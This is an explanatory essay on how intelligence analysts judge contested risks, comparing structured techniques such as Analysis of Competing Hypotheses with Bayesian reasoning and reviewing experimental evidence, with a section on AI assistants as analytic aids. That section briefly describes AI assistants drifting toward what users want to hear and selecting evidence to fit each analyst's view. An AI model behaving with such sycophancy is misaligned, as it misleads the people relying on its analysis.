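# Can AI assistants improve expert judgement about contested risks?

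## What would it mean to improve expert judgement about a contested risk?

Governments often have to act on dangers that nobody can measure directly, such as a foreign state that may be building a weapon or a new disease that may spread widely. They ask experts, who answer with a number ("20%") or, more often, a phrase ("unlikely"). A risk is contested when informed experts give very different probabilities for a possible harm and there is no early way to settle who is right. Catastrophe from advanced AI is a current example.

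Intelligence agencies have had to judge contested risks for decades. Their main method is the structured analytic technique, a written step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. A newer method is to consult an AI assistant while forming a judgement. These assistants are built on large language models, which are software that has learned to write from huge amounts of text. Whether either method improves expert judgement depends on what counts as an improvement, and people who argue about these tools often mean different things by it.

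### How experts' probabilities go wrong

Knowing a subject well does not make someone good at estimating probabilities about it. *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (National Research Council, 2011), a review of the evidence for US intelligence agencies, notes that experienced stock analysts often do little better than chance at picking profitable portfolios. Doctors did no better at predicting which of their HIV patients who used drugs would keep taking their medicine, and foreign policy specialists barely beat well-informed lay people at predicting political events. The review attributes this partly to experts rarely finding out how bad their predictions are, because hindsight leads them to exaggerate what they knew beforehand and vague forecasts let them claim success afterwards.

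The errors come in different forms, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Bias is error that leans in one direction. In 1998 India tested a nuclear weapon and surprised US intelligence. Heuer (2007), in *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, traced the failure to an unquestioned assumption that any preparations would be visible. Analysts saw none and concluded that no test was near. But the United States had spotted India's preparations in 1995 and 1996 and pressed it into cancelling, so India knew it had reason to hide them in 1998.

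Random scatter in experts' judgements has no consistent direction. In 1951 an official US estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped found modern intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had produced the estimate what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from one in five to four in five. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now prescribes a scale for such language. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as 55–80% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. This removes some of the scatter, but the scale starts at 1%, so it has no phrase for the smaller probabilities that some disputes about catastrophe depend on.

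A person's probability judgements are incoherent when they conflict with one another by breaking the rules of probability, for instance the rule that if exactly one of several hypotheses must be true, their probabilities sum to 100%. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle about a detainee who belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The probabilities for the four tribes should have summed to 100%, but the total averaged 154% in one half of the sample and 177% in the other. The same analysts' probabilities that the detainee was friendly or hostile summed to almost exactly 100%, so splitting the question into finer parts had inflated the total.

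### Measuring accuracy

The tribe puzzle is useful because it has a right answer. Mandel and colleagues told the analysts what share of the region's population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), and how common each of twelve attributes, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. They also listed which attributes the detainee had. From this information, one can calculate the correct probability that the detainee belongs to each tribe (8%, 15%, 46% and 31%), provided the attributes are independent of one another within each tribe.

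Mean absolute error is the average distance between a person's probabilities and the correct ones. Take an analyst who shrugs and gives each tribe 25%:

Distances: 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17; 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10; 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21; 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06

Mean absolute error: (0.17 + 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.06) ÷ 4 = 0.135

The real analysts had an average error of 0.23, compared with the 0.33 that Mandel and colleagues calculated for numbers drawn at random. The analysts would have done better by giving every tribe the same probability, and better still by ignoring the twelve attributes and copying the tribes' shares of the population, which gives an error of 0.095. Those shares are base rates, meaning how common something is before anyone considers evidence about the particular case. The comparison with equal probabilities is a little unfair to the analysts, because equal probabilities have a low error whenever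 the true probabilities are fairly similar, even though they give no information about which tribe is most likely.

Outside puzzles nobody knows the correct probability, only whether the thing happened. For that case forecasters use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that did not would score:

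Squared differences: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a worse score than that would have done better to say nothing.

Calibration is a narrower idea, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated expert calls 70% likely will occur. But a calibrated expert can still be of little use. If it rains on three days in ten in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Coherence is limited in the same way, since four probabilities can add up to 100% even if all of them are wrong.

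These measures are hard to apply to contested risks. Mean absolute error requires a known correct probability. The Brier score and calibration require many outcomes, but a dispute about a rare or distant harm may yield only one, decades later, or none. A single outcome would be weak evidence of which expert judged better. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 5% probability, another gives it 30%, and it does not happen. The first expert gets the better Brier score (0.0025 against 0.09), but an event with a true probability of 30% fails to happen seven times in ten, so the second expert may still have been right. Any claim that a tool improves judgement about such a risk therefore depends on evidence from other questions, whose answers become known, and on an argument that the improvement carries over.

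### Better experts, better groups and better-looking reasoning

A tool might make individual experts more accurate. It might make a group's combined estimate, which is often what a government uses, more accurate. Or it might improve the parts of the reasoning that a reader can check on the page, such as whether the author names sources, states assumptions and considers alternatives. Improving one of these may not improve the others.

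Making individual experts more accurate need not make the group more accurate. Suppose the right answer to some question is 30%, and four experts say 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. They are off by 15 points on average, but the mean of their answers is exactly 30% because the low guesses cancel the high ones. Now suppose they all use the same assistant, and it moves every one of them to 40%. Each expert is now 10 points off, which is better for two of them and no worse for the other two, but the group's mean is now 10 points off as well. Averaging cannot remove this correlated error because all four experts share it.

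A group's estimates can also improve without any of its members learning anything. Mandel and colleagues took 50 analysts' answers to the tribe puzzle, adjusted each person's four numbers so that they summed to 100%, and then averaged them across the group. This arithmetic alone reduced the error from 0.23 for the typical analyst to 0.09 for the group.

Analysts can also reason better without making more accurate judgements. Half of the analysts in that experiment used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a structured technique in which the analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix. Mandel and colleagues asked all the analysts how useful each of the twelve attributes was, and compared the ratings with a statistical measure of how much each attribute really helped. The correlation was 0.68 among analysts who used ACH and 0.17 among the rest. A supervisor reviewing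 their reasoning would have preferred the ACH group's work, but that group's probabilities were no more accurate than the other group's.

Intelligence agencies mostly assess what is visible in a report. ODNI's directive lists nine standards of analytic tradecraft, or working methods, including describing sources, explaining uncertainty, separating information from assumption, and using charts where they help. One of the nine concerns accurate judgement. Reviewers score reports against the standards on a rating scale, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether the scale is a reliable or valid measure of quality. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND, report that the agencies' own review programmes do not try to assess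 whether the judgements were right.

Good visible reasoning has a value of its own, because readers can challenge assumptions they can see. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that structured techniques are worth using even if they improve accuracy only modestly. They leave a traceable record that colleagues can review and compare with events, and he argues that this feedback helps analysts improve. This is plausible, but it works only if somebody makes the comparison. Gustafson also holds that the discipline lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, which is a claim about accuracy and needs to be tested like any other.

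### How structured techniques spread

Former CIA officers, above all Richards Heuer and Jack Davis, developed many of these techniques, and for years analysts could choose whether to use them. That changed after American intelligence agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then wrongly judged, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Official reviews followed, and then reforms that aimed, among other things, to remove bias from analysts' judgements. Britain and other Western countries followed a similar course.

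In the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, the US Congress told the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate", and to make someone responsible for seeing that finished reports meet "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". Writers on the subject, including Mandel and colleagues, often say that the Act mandated structured analytic techniques. Neither provision uses that phrase, but the Act had that effect because of how the profession interpreted its wording. By 2007 Heuer was using "alternative analysis" to name a family of methods that included ACH, structured brainstorming and the key assumptions check, in which analysts write down and question what they have taken for granted. ODNI's directive, which cites the Act as part of its authority, then explicitly required analysts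 to "employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias".

Almost nobody had checked whether the techniques did this. Agencies adopted them because they looked as though they ought to work. A 2009 US government handbook said that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large bodies of data but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cited no evidence. In a December 2009 talk to the National Academy of Sciences, *The Evolution of Structured Analytic Techniques*, Heuer said that the agencies had tested the techniques only "through the experience of using them", and that this was "not adequate". But he doubted that tests of accuracy would get far. He argued that intelligence judgements are nearly always probabilistic, so one outcome seldom proves them right or wrong, and that analysts trust their own experience over anybody's research.

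The National Research Council's committee disagreed, and in 2011 it called for tests of performance under conditions as close as possible to real analysis. Three years later, Artner and colleagues at RAND interviewed managers and analysts and found no agency that routinely measured how structured techniques affected its work. They also read 29 CIA assessments from a two-week period in 2014 and saw no sign of a structured technique in 23. In the wider set of papers they examined, those that used one tended to cover a broader range of outcomes and separate assumptions from judgements more clearly. This comparison, which they offered as a pilot, used a small sample and assessed only visible quality. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) still treats the techniques as the established framework, to which forecasting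 methods should be added.

### Why this is the closest precedent for AI assistants

Structured techniques and AI assistants are both meant to help a knowledgeable person reason better about a question whose answer may not be known for years. They are also historically related. Heuer reported in 2007 that the CIA was already using software for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had paid for a version that would let analysts in different agencies compare their matrices online.

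The agencies adopted the older techniques without measuring accuracy, and they may be doing the same with AI. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said of adopting AI, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Haste does not prove that nobody is testing, and the promise to correct course is worth something, but the agency can keep that promise only if it measures how accurate its judgements are.

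The precedent is imperfect, because an AI assistant can do part of the work itself. The ACH software of 2007 was a form, and the analyst still had to think of the hypotheses and fill in every cell. An assistant can propose the hypotheses, find the evidence, rate it and write up the conclusion. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as policymakers delegating their senses and their "sense-making" to an agency. The analyst can now delegate some of that sense-making to an assistant. If the assistant weighs evidence better than the analyst does, this could improve judgement in ways that a blank matrix could not. Delegation also means that an orderly page of reasoning no longer shows that a person did the reasoning. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, a naval intelligence analyst's essay in the same journal, warns that digital platforms which reward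 "speed and legibility" can make deeper understanding harder to sustain.

Unlike a printed procedure, an assistant can also adapt to its user. It can tell one analyst that they have skipped the base rate and another that they have never considered deception. But the same flexibility lets it drift towards whatever the user seems to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Two analysts with opposite views who fill in the same matrix at least work through the same rows and columns. If they question an assistant instead, they may get different evidence, selected to fit what each of them asked.

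## How does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses work, and where does it depart from probability theory?

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) began as a method for detecting deception. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) offered it to analysts more generally to correct the common habit of picking the answer that seems most likely, checking whether the evidence fits it, and stopping if it does. Much of that evidence usually fits other answers too, so an analyst can easily collect a lot of support for the wrong one.

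### The eight steps

The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out a procedure that agencies went on to teach with small changes:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds. A hypothesis that merely lacks supporting evidence stays on the list until there is evidence against it.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments. These include the analyst's own assumptions, and things that are missing but ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true.
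3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Go down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is tentatively the most likely.
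6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if one of them were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show that the judgement needs to change.

Heuer thought step 3 was perhaps the most important because it reveals diagnosticity, or how well an item of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause it. His invented example is about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, because he might say the same thing whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if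 Iraq is planning to retaliate.

The case for ACH rests largely on these steps, and much less on the arithmetic added later. Listing the alternatives first makes it harder to settle early on a favourite. Working across the rows exposes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. Advocates expect both steps to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes.

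Heuer's main example is India's 1998 nuclear test. He argues that an analyst using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. The absence of visible preparations is not evidence against that hypothesis, since one would expect to see none if India were hiding them. The logic is right, but Heuer was writing with hindsight, and the method helps only if somebody thinks of the hypothesis in step 1.

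A finished matrix also provides an audit trail, so two analysts who disagree can compare their matrices and find the row where they differ. In 2007 Heuer reported that many CIA users liked ACH best for this purpose, and that pointing to a matrix made their arguments less personal.

### Counting only the evidence against

In 1999 Heuer let analysts choose their own notation and called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking". Later versions turned it into a score. In the version that Mandel and colleagues describe, the analyst rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) but adds up only the negative ratings. They give an example with five items of evidence:

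Hypothesis A: 2, 2, 2, 2, −2. Score: −2

Hypothesis B: 0, 0, 1, 0, −1. Score: −1

B wins, although four of the five items strongly support A and only one supports B at all. To see how much this can matter, suppose that evidence rated 2 has a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true, and that ratings of 1, 0, −1 and −2 stand for chances of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If the items are independent, the probability of seeing all five is the product:

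If A is true: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066

If B is true: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.026

On these numbers, the evidence favours A by about two and a half to one. But if a rating of −2 meant a 1% chance, B would come out ahead, because evidence that is almost impossible under a hypothesis can outweigh a lot of support for it.

Heuer concluded from such cases that no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may fit its rivals, while one inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. He presented this as a principle of scientific method. Mandel and colleagues suspect that he misapplied the ideas of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific hypotheses can be falsified but never proved. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence analysts mostly deal with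 particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, which one report rarely settles. News that a known facility is idle makes a weapons programme less likely, but the work may be going on somewhere else.

Once evidence against a hypothesis is a matter of degree, analysts have no good reason to count it and ignore the evidence in favour. Heuer was right that analysts are too impressed by evidence that fits every hypothesis, but such evidence is worthless only when it fits them all equally well. An item that fits hypothesis A much better than hypothesis B favours A, whether the analyst records this as a plus for A or a minus for B.

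### Bayes' theorem and the four tribes

Probability theory already has a rule for combining evidence, Bayes' theorem. The CIA sponsored research on it during the Cold War, and one of the participants, Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explained it in terms of odds:

Revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. It expresses diagnosticity as a number. Suppose an analyst puts the odds of war at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), and foreign troops then move to the border. If the analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the odds double to 2 to 4 (a 33% chance).

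With more than two hypotheses, an analyst multiplies each hypothesis's base rate by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Dividing each product by the total of all the products gives probabilities that sum to 100%.

Mandel and colleagues' puzzle about the detainee shows what happens when an analyst leaves part of this out. The table gives the probability that a member of each tribe would match him on each attribute. Where he lacks an attribute, the figure is the share of the tribe that also lacks it. For example, 90% of the Acanda practise a religion and he does not, so the Acanda figure is 0.10.

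| The detainee | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is under 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Uses social media | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Speaks Zebin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Is employed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Does not practise a religion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Is not from a large family | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Was not educated to age 16 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
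| Does not have high social status | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Speaks Zimban | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Has no political affiliation | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Does not have fair skin | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

"Naive Bayes" is the version of the calculation that treats the attributes as independent within each tribe, so that one can simply multiply down each column. For Acanda:

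0.10 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.00000927

The other columns work the same way, and the base rates then come in:

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (millionths) | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Share of total, without base rates | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Base rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood × base rate (millionths) | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
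| Correct probability | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

Conda's 46%, for instance, is 2.56 ÷ (0.46 + 0.82 + 2.56 + 1.71). Acanda fits the evidence best, but only one person in twenty belongs to that tribe. Conda fits nearly as well and is six times as common. Someone who ignored the base rates would choose Acanda, the least likely of the four.

ACH can fail to separate the tribes at all. If an analyst marks a cell −2 where the table has 0.10, −1 where it has 0.25, and gives no penalty elsewhere, every tribe scores −7. The rows on clothing and skin contain no figure low enough to earn a mark, so an analyst at step 4 might well delete them. But multiplying the figures in the other ten rows leaves Acanda tied with Bango, and Conda with Dengo, so only the clothing and skin rows separate each pair. A stricter analyst who also gave −1 for 0.40 would put Dengo last with −9, although it is the second most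 likely tribe.

### The objections and the replies

An analyst using ACH could include base rates by giving the tribes' shares of the population their own row, since step 2 allows the analyst to list anything relevant. On the same scale, Acanda's 5% scores −2 and Bango's 20% scores −1, and the totals become −9, −8, −7 and −7, which is the right order except for the tie at the top. But Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, point out that ACH offers no guidance on base rates, so analysts would have to think of this themselves. The row would also have a limited effect, because a tribe making up one in a million of the population would get the same −2 as Acanda. This is a serious defect in a method for judging rare dangers.

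Another objection is that nobody has defined "consistent". Mandel and colleagues note that it could mean how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that they go together. The first two can differ widely. For example, 75% of the Acanda speak Zimban, but only about 9% of Zimban speakers are Acanda.

Heuer suggested that analysts could write in each cell of the matrix the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which Bayes' theorem requires. According to Dhami and colleagues, a British defence intelligence handbook also has analysts judge this probability, but then has them convert their answers to scores from 0 to 4 and add them up. Adding the scores understates strong evidence against a hypothesis, because a likelihood close to zero should almost eliminate the hypothesis, while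 a score of 0 only leaves its total unchanged.

Vague marks can also reverse a conclusion. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against B. All three analysts give A five marks of −1, for a total of −5. They differ only in how readily they use −2, so B gets −6 from the first analyst, −5 from the second and −3 from the third. Under the rule, the first should favour A, the second should call it a tie and the third should favour B.

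The problem of related evidence is harder, and it affects Bayes' theorem too. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse. But naive Bayes would also count the items twice. In the tribe puzzle, the share of each tribe that is under 40 equals the share that does not practise a religion, so these could be the same people. If they are, the detainee's lack of religion adds no information beyond his age, and one should drop that row. Bango then leads with 47% and Conda falls to 16%. The "correct" answer therefore depends heavily on an unstated assumption about how age and religion are related within each tribe.

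Zlotnick encountered this difficulty in the CIA's research. If a large country has threatened its neighbour and put its forces on alert, an analyst may expect it to move troops to the border whether or not it plans to invade. The troop movement would have been strong evidence on its own, but after the earlier signs its likelihood ratio is about one. Bayes' theorem can handle this if someone estimates each likelihood given the evidence already counted.

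Defenders most often reply that critics are holding ACH to the wrong standard, because it was meant to rank hypotheses, not to yield probabilities. Heuer, Good and colleagues (2004), in *ACH0*, a description of an early ACH program, state that it "does not and cannot provide detailed and accurate probabilities". This answers the complaint that the scores are not probabilities, but a ranking can also be wrong, and ignoring base rates puts the least likely tribe first. Even a correct ranking is not always enough. The detainee has a 54% probability of being hostile, because Conda and Acanda are hostile tribes, but nobody could work out that figure from the order of the four tribes. Heuer himself wanted reports to tell decision-makers how likely each alternative was.

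He also told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If the result looked wrong, he said, they had probably left something out and should add it. This advice is sensible protection against a crude score, but it also lets analysts keep adjusting the matrix until it matches their initial beliefs, which is the bias that ACH was supposed to counter.

The better defence of ACH is practical. Heuer and colleagues argue that a mathematically sound method needs many probabilities that analysts seldom have, and that people do not consistently use impractical methods. Even the small tribe puzzle needs 48 likelihoods and four base rates. Heuer and colleagues also worried about giving users a false sense of precision. Zlotnick had recorded a similar dispute, in which critics of Bayes' theorem objected that analysts would never agree on the numbers. Its supporters replied that analysts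 disagree just as much in words, but less visibly. That reply also applies to ACH, because an analyst filling in its matrix still has to judge all 48 cells, and the marks make it harder to see how rough those judgements are.

### What software could repair

Some of these faults are bookkeeping problems that software could address. It could require a base rate for every hypothesis and a likelihood in each cell, multiply them, and scale the results to sum to 100%. It could also flag items that come from the same source.

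The program that Heuer and colleagues described did little of this. It offered two scoring methods. One counted inconsistencies, and the other multiplied a hypothesis's score by 0.85 for each inconsistent item and by about 0.72 for each very inconsistent one, then converted the scores into percentages. The second method resembles Bayes' theorem but uses neither base rates nor supporting evidence. Its designers acknowledged this in part, writing that it was "not a true Bayesian model". With the marks used above, it would give each of the four tribes 25%. At that setting, even the heaviest penalty it allows only about halves a hypothesis's score, whereas the detainee's age alone should cut the odds of Acanda against Conda ninefold.

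The weights for credible and doubtful sources are equally arbitrary. In that program, an inconsistent item counts 2 if the analyst gives it a high weight, 1 if medium and 0.5 if low. In the training that Dhami and colleagues describe, the figures are 1.4, 1 and 0.7. Suppose one high-weight item is inconsistent with hypothesis A, and one medium-weight and one low-weight item are inconsistent with B. Under the program's weights, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, so B ranks first because a lower score is better. A ranks first under the training's weights, with 1.4 against 1.7 for B.

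Newer tools use language models to fill in the matrix. In *GroundWork* (2026), the model marks each item of evidence as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim, and puts the most diagnostic items at the top. Analysts can override any mark and see how the comparison changes. Keeping supporting evidence in view improves on the old rule, but three labels cannot distinguish a likelihood of 0.10 from one of 0.40. *Before the Action* (2026) tests how well language models generate hypotheses. ACH is one of the techniques it gives them, with the usual marks for consistent, inconsistent and not applicable. If a model marked every likelihood of 0.25 or less as inconsistent and then counted the marks, the four tribes would tie again, with five each.

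Even with better arithmetic, someone would still have to judge the inputs. No program can calculate the probability of a hypothesis that nobody has listed, and outside puzzles, analysts can rarely look up the likelihoods in a table. Credibility ratings are a particular problem because people's opinion of a source depends partly on whether they already believe its story. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who claimed in 1962 to have seen what looked like missiles near Havana. He suggests that an analyst who doubted them might have done so because sending missiles to Cuba seemed too foolish for the Soviet Union.

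## Did analysts judge better when they used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses?

Intelligence professionals often defend Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) by arguing that a method with poor arithmetic can still help people who would reason even worse without it. Two of the researchers behind the tribe puzzle had worked for several years with specialists in analytic methods, and they repeatedly encountered the view that analysts had "nothing to lose" by using such techniques. Mandel and colleagues tested that view directly in their experiment with the puzzle.

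### The trial with 50 British analysts

The analysts were taking a training course at a British intelligence organisation. On average, they were 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of ACH training before the puzzle, and the other half to the same training afterwards. Everyone worked alone, on paper. The trained group had to follow the eight steps. The untrained group could use any approach, but their instructions told them to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, identify the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. ACH includes much the same advice, so the trial measured what the rest of the method added.

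The trained analysts had a mean absolute error of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the untrained analysts and 0.33 for random answers. The gap between the groups could easily be luck, since about one experiment in seven would produce a gap at least as big if ACH had no effect (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from an error 0.02 lower with ACH to an error 0.11 higher. These results are too uncertain to establish that ACH can make judgements worse, although Mandel and colleagues argue that it can and calculate a 62% chance that a randomly chosen ACH user would be less accurate than a randomly chosen untrained analyst. The trial does count against a large benefit, since even a reduction of 0.02 would remove only about a tenth of the untrained analysts' error.

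Most of the gap in error came from probabilities that summed to more than 100%. The trained analysts' probabilities summed to 177%, compared with 154% for the untrained analysts, although this difference could also be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted everyone's probabilities to sum to 100%, the gap in error shrank to 0.01. So ACH users were about as good as the others at telling the tribes apart, but they overstated the probabilities more, and ACH has no step for checking the total.

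Defenders of ACH say it is meant to rank hypotheses, so the researchers also checked the analysts' rankings. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the correct order and 0 means no relation to it, the analysts averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. Both figures are poor, and the difference between them is negligible.

The trained group was much better at one task, judging how useful each of the twelve attributes was. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the attributes' actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

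Yet ACH users did not turn this knowledge into better answers. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that working along the rows of the matrix should help analysts notice the useful items, but that analysts must then combine those items by adding up coarse negative marks. An analyst can learn from the matrix that age is one of the best clues and still have no good way to turn that into a probability.

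Another result fits this explanation. Untrained analysts who rated the attributes well also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but this link almost disappeared among ACH users (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this and want to see it replicated. With 25 people in each group, two correlations can easily differ this much by chance.

### What the analysts did with the method

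Dhami and colleagues studied what the same 50 analysts wrote while they worked. Some untrained analysts wrote too little to classify, so several totals in the last column are below 25.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve attributes | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
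| Used base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Left two or more tribes tied | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The first three rows show that the analysts trained in ACH were more thorough. But they used base rates, about which ACH gives no guidance, much less often than the untrained analysts did. The untrained analysts were still no better at picking the right tribe. One possible reason is that base rates alone point to Dengo, the largest tribe, so they help only someone who combines them properly with the attributes.

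The ACH users' inconsistency is more surprising. Only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule consistently from item to item, though a written procedure should at least make people treat similar evidence alike. (The comparison with the untrained group is weak here because it rests on nine people.) Nine of the 25 ACH users also reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. Heuer told analysts to make the decision themselves, so departing from the matrix isn't necessarily a mistake. But it means that a colleague who reads the matrix to find out why the analyst chose Dengo will not find the reason there.

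Only five of the trained analysts counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH requires, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers also resisted ACH after training and repeated instructions. The trial therefore may not show how well ACH works when analysts follow it fully. But following it fully seems unlikely to have produced better answers to the tribe puzzle, because strict counting tends to produce ties there and uses less of the evidence. Agencies can only train analysts and hope that they comply, so what analysts do after training is what matters in practice.

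The trial can't show whether using a matrix is better than not using one, because it compared trained analysts who drew a matrix with untrained analysts who mostly drew one too. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 16 drew a matrix without being asked, and 14 of those put the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, as ACH does.

### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer recommended ACH largely to counter bias, which it might do without improving scores on a puzzle. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested it on a messier problem in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*. The same team also published the experiment in a journal (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008). The 24 volunteers worked for a large research company, and half had been intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. They were asked to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The US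 Navy had suggested three causes: a crew member rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. The volunteers read 60 items of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, divided 100 points among the three causes.

The researchers chose the evidence so that the first two batches favoured ramming and sabotage. The later batches undermined both and left friction as the best explanation, in the researchers' opinion. Someone who weighed all the evidence evenly should therefore have moved towards friction. ACH users raised friction from 23 points to 32, while the others lowered it from 30 to 29. This difference favours ACH but could be due to chance, because individual answers varied so much. Both groups still gave ramming the most points at the end.

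The researchers measured confirmation bias by testing whether people who already believed in a particular cause rated the next batch of evidence as more favourable to it. They did, whether or not they used ACH. The correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. People mostly showed the bias by giving more weight to supporting evidence when it favoured the cause they already believed in. They seldom misread evidence against that cause as evidence for it.

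The effect of ACH appeared to differ with the volunteers' experience. Among those who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, so the method seemed to remove most of the bias. Among former and current analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could be chance. ACH appeared to help only people outside the profession for which Heuer had written it. But the result for novices comes from seven people who used ACH and five who did not. The statistical test also treated nine observations from each person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

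Nobody has conclusively established what caused the Iowa explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy. Cheikes and colleagues describe an earlier test, by Folker in 1999, that used problems with known answers. In that test, ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

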